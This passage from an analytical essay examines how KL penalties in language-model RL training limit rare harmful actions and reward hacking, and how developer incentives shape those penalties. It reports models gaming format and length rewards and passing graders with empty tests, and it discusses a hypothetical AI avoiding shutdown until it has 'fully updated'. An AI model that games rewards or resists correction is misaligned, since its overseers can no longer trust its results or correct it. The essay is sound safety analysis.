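As long as u is larger than w, errors weaken the signal, but greater accuracy still means a higher average reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the effect of a penalty on the overall split between right and wrong answers when checks are noisy. The penalty pulls the odds of a right answer back towards those of the reference policy, which holds accuracy down when u is larger than w and limits its fall when u is smaller. In that model, the penalty doesn't affect which wrong answers the policy gives.

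Exploitable errors are different, because some wrong replies may pass far more often than others. Liao and colleagues wanted their model to describe what it observed before answering, and rewarded it for using the right format. Some replies used the correct tags but left out the observation. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model added extra tags to collect it. The rules worked as written, and the weak anchor of 0.0001 in the standard settings didn't prevent the tricks. The programming exploit in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also relied on an error in an automatic rule, which let an empty test function pass the grader.

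A full KL anchor offers some protection in such cases, because it preserves the reference policy's odds between replies with equal rewards. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and uses a trick that fools the check once in a million. Both earn 1, so the anchored policy uses the trick about once for every 100,000 honest solutions. If the reference policy uses the trick more often than it solves the problem, the anchored policy does too. Without an anchor, the two replies still earn the same reward, so how often the policy uses each depends on how training goes.

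### What removal says about developers

Both the better-maximization view and the training-aid view can explain why developers dropped the penalty. A reward that can be checked has fewer errors for the penalty to correct, and clipping may already keep training stable enough. Restraint that sacrifices performance poorly describes what these developers did, because they dropped the penalty when they judged that it was unnecessary or slowed improvement. But the evidence comes only from developers who publish their methods. The DAPO team complained that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 concealed key training details, and a developer who kept a penalty out of caution may never have mentioned it.

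The removals also don't show what keeping the anchor would have done. A check on the final answer doesn't measure the rest of the reply, including whether the working is readable and whether the model invents a justification for a correct guess. An anchor penalizes changes in such habits even when they don't affect the score. Without that penalty, the habits could change and a test of mathematical accuracy wouldn't detect it.

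## How far a KL anchor limits rare harms, and whether the limit lasts

On the restraint view, a regularizer should keep a rare harmful action rare, even if nobody foresaw the harm. Suppose the reference policy takes such an action once in a million replies, and training moves the new policy 10 nats away from the reference. That distance limits how common the action can become, whatever the training reward.

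### A bound on one rare action

Let ε be the action's probability under the reference policy and p its probability after training. Now treat all the other actions as a single alternative. Merging actions can't increase a KL divergence, because it only removes ways of telling the two policies apart. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) uses the same step to compare the probabilities of a single event. It gives

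KL(π‖π0) ≥ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

The right-hand side contains p log(1/ε), a second term in ε that is never negative, and minus the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. That entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the second term and rearranging,

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε)

The bound also follows from a more general inequality in *Robust and Scalable Variational Bayes* (2025). The same bound holds for a set of harmful actions with total probability ε.

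With ε at one in a million and a divergence of 10 nats, the bound on the probability of the harmful action is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. This bound is nearly tight, since a policy that takes the harmful action 76% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference is only 10 nats from it. Starting with a rarer action helps surprisingly little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of ε. For an action that the reference policy takes once in a trillion replies, 10 nats still allows a probability of about 39%.

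### Limiting the average or limiting every action

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios. In the 76% policy, the harmful action has become about 760,000 times more likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 13.5. A quantilizer limits the ratio itself. With q = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, no action can become more than 22,026 times more likely, so the harmful action's probability is at most 2.2%. If the quantilizer keeps only whole actions, each of them becomes more likely by that same factor, so the quantilizer is also 10 nats from the reference.

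The table shows the highest probability that a one-in-a-million action can reach.

| Divergence (nats) | Any policy at that KL divergence | Quantilizer at that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

Even a tenth of a nat leaves room for the action to become about 12,000 times more common.

Both limits belong to a family called the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α is

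(1/(α − 1)) × log of the average under π0 of (π(a)/π0(a))^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. A limit of 10 on the order-2 divergence allows the harmful action a probability of about 15%, between the other two figures. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) uses this family of divergences to bound how much a rare event's probability can differ between two models.

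People who want stable training may prefer the weaker limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the usual clipping because it depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold change that triggers clipping, although the divergence is negligible (about 0.004 nats). A fall from 0.99 to 0.8 often escapes clipping, although the divergence is much larger (at least 0.43 nats). The criticism is fair if the goal is efficient learning, but the hundredfold rise is the more alarming change for a designer worried about rare harms. Changing a regularizer to improve training could therefore make it worse at limiting those harms.

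### Errors with heavy tails

The bound limits how often a rare action happens, but the average result also depends on how extreme that action is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit may not restrain the average proxy reward at all. They split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error, and consider errors with a heavy tail, meaning the probability that the error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

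Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. Errors above one million then occur once in a trillion replies. Consider a policy that gives those replies a total probability of 0.001 and otherwise copies the reference. Its divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

If the policy gives a probability of 0.001 to errors above one million, the average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. With β = 1, the KL penalty is 0.02. If the policy instead gives a probability of one in a million to errors above one billion, the gain is again at least 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats.

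The general proof follows the same pattern. If a policy gives probability c/t to errors above t, those errors contribute at least c to the average. With c fixed, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, for any heavy-tailed error. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the penalized objective J has no maximum. The formula for πᵦ also fails, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true reward has a light tail, a policy whose divergence shrinks to zero ends up with no more true reward than the reference. They call unlimited proxy reward with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the resulting policy is about as good as the one before training. Serious damage requires the harm itself to have a heavy tail. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog post on the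 result, one of its writers noted that KL divergence barely restricts the average of anything heavy-tailed. If harm followed the 1/x² rule, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference could do 1,000 more units of harm on average, while a quantilizer at the same distance could raise average harm by only 2%.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If they are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then according to Kwa and colleagues the anchored policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption, and their example shows why it is hard to relax. True rewards in the example are normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy's errors are normal with standard deviation 2 for actions whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other actions. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Even so, almost all the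 very high scores belong to actions within that range that have large errors, so selecting ever higher scores never yields an average true reward above 1.

A quantilizer with a very small q has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues studied choosing at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Under somewhat stronger conditions, including independence, they proved that as the threshold rises without limit, this method gives no more true reward than the reference policy if the errors have heavier tails than the true reward. The blog post adds that a fixed cap on the odds ratio still leaves some gain.

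### Whether training finds such policies

These theorems show that bad policies exist close to the reference, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a penalty would more often increase both reward and divergence. A commenter on the blog post objected that training would have to sample the extreme replies before it could reinforce them, and that their huge rewards would make them easy to spot. The writers conceded the point and changed their description of detecting such a policy from "impossible" to "difficult". They were more worried about future training methods that optimize better, or whose internal workings people can't inspect.

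The worked example supports the commenter, at least at first. A billion replies sampled from the reference policy would have only about a 0.1% chance of including an error above one million. But a policy could first learn to produce moderate errors, which might make larger ones easier to find.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They also scored 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extremes, they then searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than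 0.03 in average reward.

This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the tail of the reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of its errors. Rewards tied to real-world outcomes may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and clipping the rewards would remove the agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

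Where clipping the reward is acceptable, it rules out catastrophic Goodhart. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward model's score with the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that a person would prefer the reply to a reference reply. Bounded rewards also limit the factor by which a KL-anchored policy can raise any output's probability. According to *GARDO* (2025), the anchored policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two outputs by exp(difference in reward/β). If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

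| β | Largest possible rise in an action's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times |
| 0.04 | 72 billion times |

With β = 0.1, the anchored policy therefore gives the same protection against a one-in-a-million action as a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.04, it gives no useful protection against that action. The same calculation suggested that common penalties do not harm accuracy in mathematics. A penalty that lets a rare correct answer become the usual one also lets a rare harmful action become the usual one if it earns an equal reward.

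The limit also requires β to stay fixed. Some developers set a target divergence instead, and the controller that Lambert describes lowers β by up to 2% at a time whenever the policy's divergence from the reference is below the target. Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors would be especially dangerous under this method. Once rare extreme errors supply most of the proxy reward, a policy held to a fixed divergence gains more by making those errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary replies good. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

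Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tried replacing the KL penalty with Rényi divergences of higher order. The worked example shows why this might help, since its policy is 0.02 nats from the reference by KL but 13.8 nats by the order-2 divergence. They proved that limiting a divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails, but not the 1/x² tail in the example.

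Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and created heavy tails artificially by raising the proxy reward to a power. The eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 and a reward of 3 into 6,561. With a KL penalty, a higher proxy reward no longer reliably came with a higher score from a stronger reward model. With higher-order penalties, the two rose together more steadily. Part of the improvement may come from stronger regularization, since β was 1 throughout and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence. The experiment shows what could happen with heavy-tailed rewards, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that current reward models have them.

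### When the reference policy only imitates people

All these limits depend on how rarely the reference policy takes the harmful action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference policy may take it too often. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write, and such a model can give a non-negligible probability to actions that no trusted person would take.

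Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure of prediction, since KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never does. Staying close to a good imitator therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

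Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so data from that period can't lower its relative weight. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then switches to maximizing the reward therefore adds a one-time divergence of about 20 × log 2 = 13.9 nats. After that, the imitator also assigns high probability to the new behaviour, so continuing it adds almost no divergence.

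More training data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before. As these events occur, the simplest one remaining becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B tested part of the argument. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student, and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An ordinary KL penalty either prevented learning or became irrelevant once the policy found a high-reward strategy. The policy was then built so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget.

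With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which further silence became more likely under Mixtral's own probabilities. With 10 nats, the policy did not reliably stay silent, even though it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

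Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly meets a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained policy was further from human behaviour than its KL budget suggested. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can use its KL budget to make a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It doesn't test the more worrying claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple enough for an imitator to give it weight, since silence is simple for other reasons.

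A quantilizer with the same reference policy would have the same problem. If Mixtral produces a silent teacher in one of every 22,000 conversations and those conversations score highest, a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ would choose them nearly every time.

They propose replacing the reference with a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person being imitated assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses put an action at 10%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the person correctly, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence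 from the person.

The proof concerns an algorithm that nobody can yet run efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the algorithm could hold back superhuman performance and that the system would sometimes have to wait for help. A developer who adopted it mainly for safety would be accepting these drawbacks, which fits the restraint view better than the claim that a KL anchor only corrects the reward.

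### A penalty that fades as confidence grows

The bounds apply only while the developer keeps the anchor. If the anchor's purpose is to correct for uncertainty about the reward, the developer should weaken it as that uncertainty falls. For example, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to give cautious scores, they found the penalty unnecessary.

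On the better-maximization view, this is a success. But the comparison used win rates, which can't reveal a harm that occurs once in a million replies. To be 95% confident that a harm is rarer than that, a developer would need to examine about 3 million replies without seeing it. A developer could therefore have good evidence that the anchor no longer helps average performance but almost no evidence about the rare harms it also limited.

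Yudkowsky raised a related worry about AI systems uncertain of their own goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between MIRI and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The hope was that a system that knows it is unsure what people want would let them correct it or switch it off.

For example, suppose a system assigns equal probability to three goals and assumes that people know which one is right. If it acts on a guess, it scores 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.33. If it lets people switch it off and do the job themselves, it scores 0.7, so it defers. But if it can also watch people until it has learned the goal and then act, it scores 0.95. It then has an incentive to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning. Once it has "fully updated", it has no uncertainty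 left to make it defer.

This ends well if the right goal was one of the three. Otherwise, the system becomes just as confident in a wrong goal and resists correction anyway. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, but learning more would never make it question whether to make paperclips.

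The comparison with a KL anchor is imperfect because β is set in the training code, and nothing the policy learns can lower it. The developer can lower it, though, and a developer whose candidate reward functions all omit the same harm can also gather evidence, become confident, and remove the penalty while the reward still omits that harm. Supporters of restraint would keep a limit that doesn't depend on confidence in the reward. If the reward has become accurate, however, that limit reduces performance with no benefit.

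### Repeated training

Repeatedly making the trained policy the new reference weakens the anchor in proportion to the number of rounds, which can make rare harms much more likely. Suppose a harmful action has a probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the harmful action by e.

| Rounds of training | Probability of the harmful action |
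|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

Each round moves the policy at most about 0.12 nats from the previous round's policy. A developer who measured only the latest step would see a small, steady divergence while the probability of the action rose from near zero to near one. This calculation assumes that the policy reaches its optimum in every round. Ackermann and colleagues found in experiments that resets can improve the gold reward, but they measured the quality of typical summaries, so their results don't show what happens to rare actions.

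One way to make the limit last is to fix a total KL budget and always measure it from the original reference. *To limit impact limit KL divergence* proposes this and compares the result to a quantilizer. The system uses up the budget as it acts, then continues as the original model would. An extreme proxy reward can outweigh a penalty but not a fixed budget. The proposal leaves open how a system might plan around its budget after noticing that it has already taken an unlikely action. The teacher experiment suggests that the budget would have to be small, because 20 nats at the start of a conversation was enough to change the rest of it.

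### Delegation

Even a lasting limit on a system's own actions may not limit what other systems do on its behalf. Suppose the reference policy delegates 5% of its tasks to another AI system. A policy that delegates every task has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the reference. The divergence is the same whether the other system is a spelling checker or a planner far more capable than the policy, because the penalty applies to the request, not to what the other system does with it.

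*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues more generally that the penalty limits changes in actions, while designers want to limit changes in outcomes. The post is still fairly optimistic, because training mostly reinforces kinds of action that have already worked. A model trained to carry someone out of a burning building through the front door wouldn't normally blow the building up to get them out faster. That reasoning is plausible for a policy that acts directly. It is less reassuring when the policy calls a delegate that searches for new plans, since training may have reinforced only the act of calling the delegate.

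A developer could try to count the delegate's actions towards the same divergence budget. This is mathematically possible because the divergence over a sequence of actions is the sum of the average divergences at each step. But the developer would need a trusted reference for how the delegate should behave, and access to the delegate's probabilities. The developer is unlikely to have either if the delegate belongs to another company or the system wrote it from scratch.

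The protection could weaken as reference models improve, though this is conjecture based on what the penalty measures, not on observations of trained systems delegating. If a reference model would build a powerful optimizer in one of every million tasks, a policy that always builds one is 13.8 nats away from it. If a more capable reference model would do so in 5% of tasks, the distance falls to 3 nats, and the same penalty strength discourages that policy far less.

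## How much of this safety a performance-seeking developer would buy anyway

The claim that only genuine restraint adds anything to safety rests on an argument about what developers would do anyway:

1. If a penalty raises true performance, developers will adopt it for profit.
2. Persuading them to adopt it therefore changes little.
3. A stronger penalty than that lowers performance, so developers need some other reason to adopt it, such as a law or concern for other people.
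4. Only the stronger penalty, then, adds safety that would not have come anyway.

This conclusion is about developers' motives. It is easy to confuse with the claim that a regularizer adds safety only if the trained system holds back instead of maximizing a better objective.

### Whose losses count

A toy example separates the two claims. Let k be the distance from the reference policy π0 that a developer allows, so a stronger penalty means a smaller k. Suppose the developer gains 10k − k² and other people suffer harm of 0.5k². These formulas are invented, but their shape is plausible because training improves the model at first and then overoptimizes it, while harm to outsiders grows at an increasing rate as the model moves away from familiar behaviour.

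| Distance k | Developer's gain | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 3.33 (best for everyone) | 22.2 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 5 (best for the developer) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 24.5 | −3.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | −16 |

Lowering k from 5 to 3.33 reduces the developer's gain by 2.8 and other people's losses by 6.9. Setting k to 5 maximizes the developer's gain, while 3.33 maximizes the net benefit, 10k − 1.5k². A developer might choose 3.33 out of concern for others, or because a court makes it pay for the harm, in which case 3.33 is also its most profitable choice. The trained system is the same either way. Choosing 3.33 sacrifices some of the developer's own gain, but it is ordinary maximization once everyone's gains and losses are counted. So the safety question here depends on whose losses the developer counts, not on whether the system "really" maximizes.

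The developer loses very little from the first steps of restraint, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak. Going from 5 to 4.9 reduces the developer's payoff by 0.01 and the harm to others by about 0.5. A developer who had to bear only a third of the harm would choose 4.29, which achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement in net benefit.

The model assumes that the harm is known, which supporters of restraint doubt. A developer who counted everyone's losses but foresaw harm of only 0.2k² would choose 4.17 and believe this was best for everyone. Caring about other people doesn't correct for harms that nobody has thought of. Giving up performance doesn't guarantee safety either. A KL anchor limits rare harms only weakly, so a developer could give up a good deal of performance for a stronger anchor and get little protection against those harms.

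### When developers don't know the best penalty

The first step of the argument depends on developers knowing which penalty is best for them. Suppose a developer trusts the proxy reward too much and trains to k = 8. If research revealed the true curve, even a selfish developer would return to k = 5. Harm to others would fall by 19.5, nearly three times the reduction from moving further to 3.33.

One reply is that the developer was losing 9 by its own measure and would have noticed eventually, so the research saved only time. A more serious reply is that better knowledge of β reduces harm only when developers have been optimizing too far by their own standards, and can increase it when they haven't been optimizing far enough. If a developer has been using k = 3 out of habit, learning the true curve leads it to raise k to 5, and harm rises from 4.5 to 12.5. This is plausible because experiments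 by He and colleagues suggested that ordinary anchors are often stronger than is best for judged performance.

Another objection is that safety still counts when a developer adds it for profit. An estimate of how dangerous a new model will be should include all of that safety, but a decision about which research to fund should consider only what the funding changes. The argument for restraint is about funding decisions, so it does not show that profitable regularizers leave systems unsafe.

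### The dispute over RLHF

Critics made a similar argument about RLHF as a whole, saying that research on it had made AI systems more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, answered in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He thought that as RLHF came to matter more, it also became more certain that other people would have developed it anyway.

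A commenter objected to this defence, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and that otherwise it was responsible for the added capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect. He added that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

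His reply also weakens the second step of the argument about regularizers. If developers would adopt a useful penalty in three years anyway, persuading them now gives people three years of extra protection, but it also brings forward the commercial benefits. Another commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had about the same effect as $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that leaving ChatGPT unreleased would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. These are all guesses about what would have happened otherwise, so they can't settle whether the safety gain was worth the acceleration.

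In the toy model, a safer method can end up doing more harm. Suppose a new regularizer halves both the developer's losses from overoptimization and the harm to others at every distance. The developer's gain becomes 10k − 0.5k² and the harm 0.25k². If the developer stayed at k = 5, the harm would fall from 12.5 to 6.25. But the developer's best choice is now k = 10, where the harm is 25, twice the original. The net benefit (the developer's gain minus the harm) also doubles, from 12.5 to 25, so whether this counts as progress depends on whether the developer's gains make up for other people's losses.

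*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that making a system safe may improve its performance instead of reducing it (the "tax" is the performance a developer gives up for safety). In a survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The survey shows that many of them accept that risk, but it isn't evidence that the tax is negative.

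### Telling safety gains from capability gains

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure which safety gains come with ordinary progress in capability. They wanted researchers to pursue differential progress, meaning safety improvements beyond those that greater capability brings. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low, while a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

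Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that a model judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
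| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Researchers often show that a KL anchor helps by reporting how often a judge prefers the model's replies, which is close to what MT-Bench measures. Developers already pursue such gains. A reduction in sycophancy would be better evidence of added safety, because sycophancy got worse as the models in this sample became more capable.

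But correlation with capability doesn't measure what developers would fund. Business customers may well pay for resistance to jailbreaks, even though it doesn't come automatically with capability. A short Effective Altruism Forum post by TW123 gives a more direct test. Research passes if it has a chance of reducing existential risk from AI and if the market, governments, the public and other outside pressures don't already give labs enough incentive to do it. A regularizer that raises performance could still pass if the commercial incentive was too weak to get it built.

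The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, in which case capability and safety would rise together without one causing the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

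The post describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. This is almost the opposite of the view that added safety must reduce performance. A researcher who found such a technique would have made safety profitable, and developers would then adopt it without persuasion. The discovery would still be a contribution to safety, even if developers adopted it for selfish reasons. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set threshold, which seems likely to exclude work of this kind.

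Later evidence supports the idea that more capable models aren't reliably safer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured models' capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with their behaviour. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, so the negative relationship may not be general.

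They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another, so developers' choices may matter. But the comparison wasn't causal, and it doesn't show whether the safer developers gave anything up. The word "safer" can also mislead, because a very weak model can count as safe without anyone having restrained it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

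### What competition does to the penalty

Competition can push a developer past even the k that would be best for it without rivals. If each developer in the original toy model gains an extra 4 for every unit by which its k exceeds its rivals', its best choice rises from 5 to 7. When every developer chooses 7, nobody gets ahead, and each gains 21 instead of 25 while the harm to others rises to 24.5. A developer that went back to 5 alone would recover 4 in performance but lose 8 by falling behind its rivals. An agreement to stop at 5 would benefit all the developers, even if none of them cared about outsiders.

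Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a related problem in which three labs choose how much computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the hazard. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

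Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the common rule cuts it to about 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for roughly 65% of that difference, averaged over the two orders of removing the contest and the shared hazard. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%. The numbers are illustrative and concern the pace of research, not the strength of a KL anchor. But the common rule counts only the labs' own stakes, so purely selfish developers could have reason, as a group, to want a limit that none of them would adopt alone.

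The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits this account. Pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe option. Subsidies are one possible remedy. According to the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a large enough subsidy to one developer can increase safety by discouraging rivals from risky competition, but subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

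Competition can increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it compete, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. The paper covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and it assumes that safety investment never makes the language model less useful. It therefore describes the safety that developers buy for profit, not safety that reduces performance.

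### What developers have been willing to pay

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and drew on economic theory and research in other industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. Several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there was limited evidence on whether they worked in the long run.

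Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can reduce performance, and recommends measuring the loss in conditions close to real use. It also aims to shrink that loss by making the safe designs perform better. This is sensible even for a developer willing to make sacrifices, since a safeguard that reduces performance less is easier to keep when rivals are close behind. But a developer's stated willingness to consider a trade-off doesn't show how much performance it would give up.

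In the clearest public decisions about KL anchors, developers have removed them, as in DAPO and GLM-5. Withholding a finished model can also cost a developer revenue, but that decision concerns release, not how hard training optimizes.

A high β alone is weak evidence that a developer would give up performance for safety. Better evidence would come from a developer who trained the same model at two penalty strengths, published both sets of results, and released the version that performed worse. Outsiders could then see how much performance the developer gave up, though they would still have to ask whether customers or regulators had made that choice profitable.
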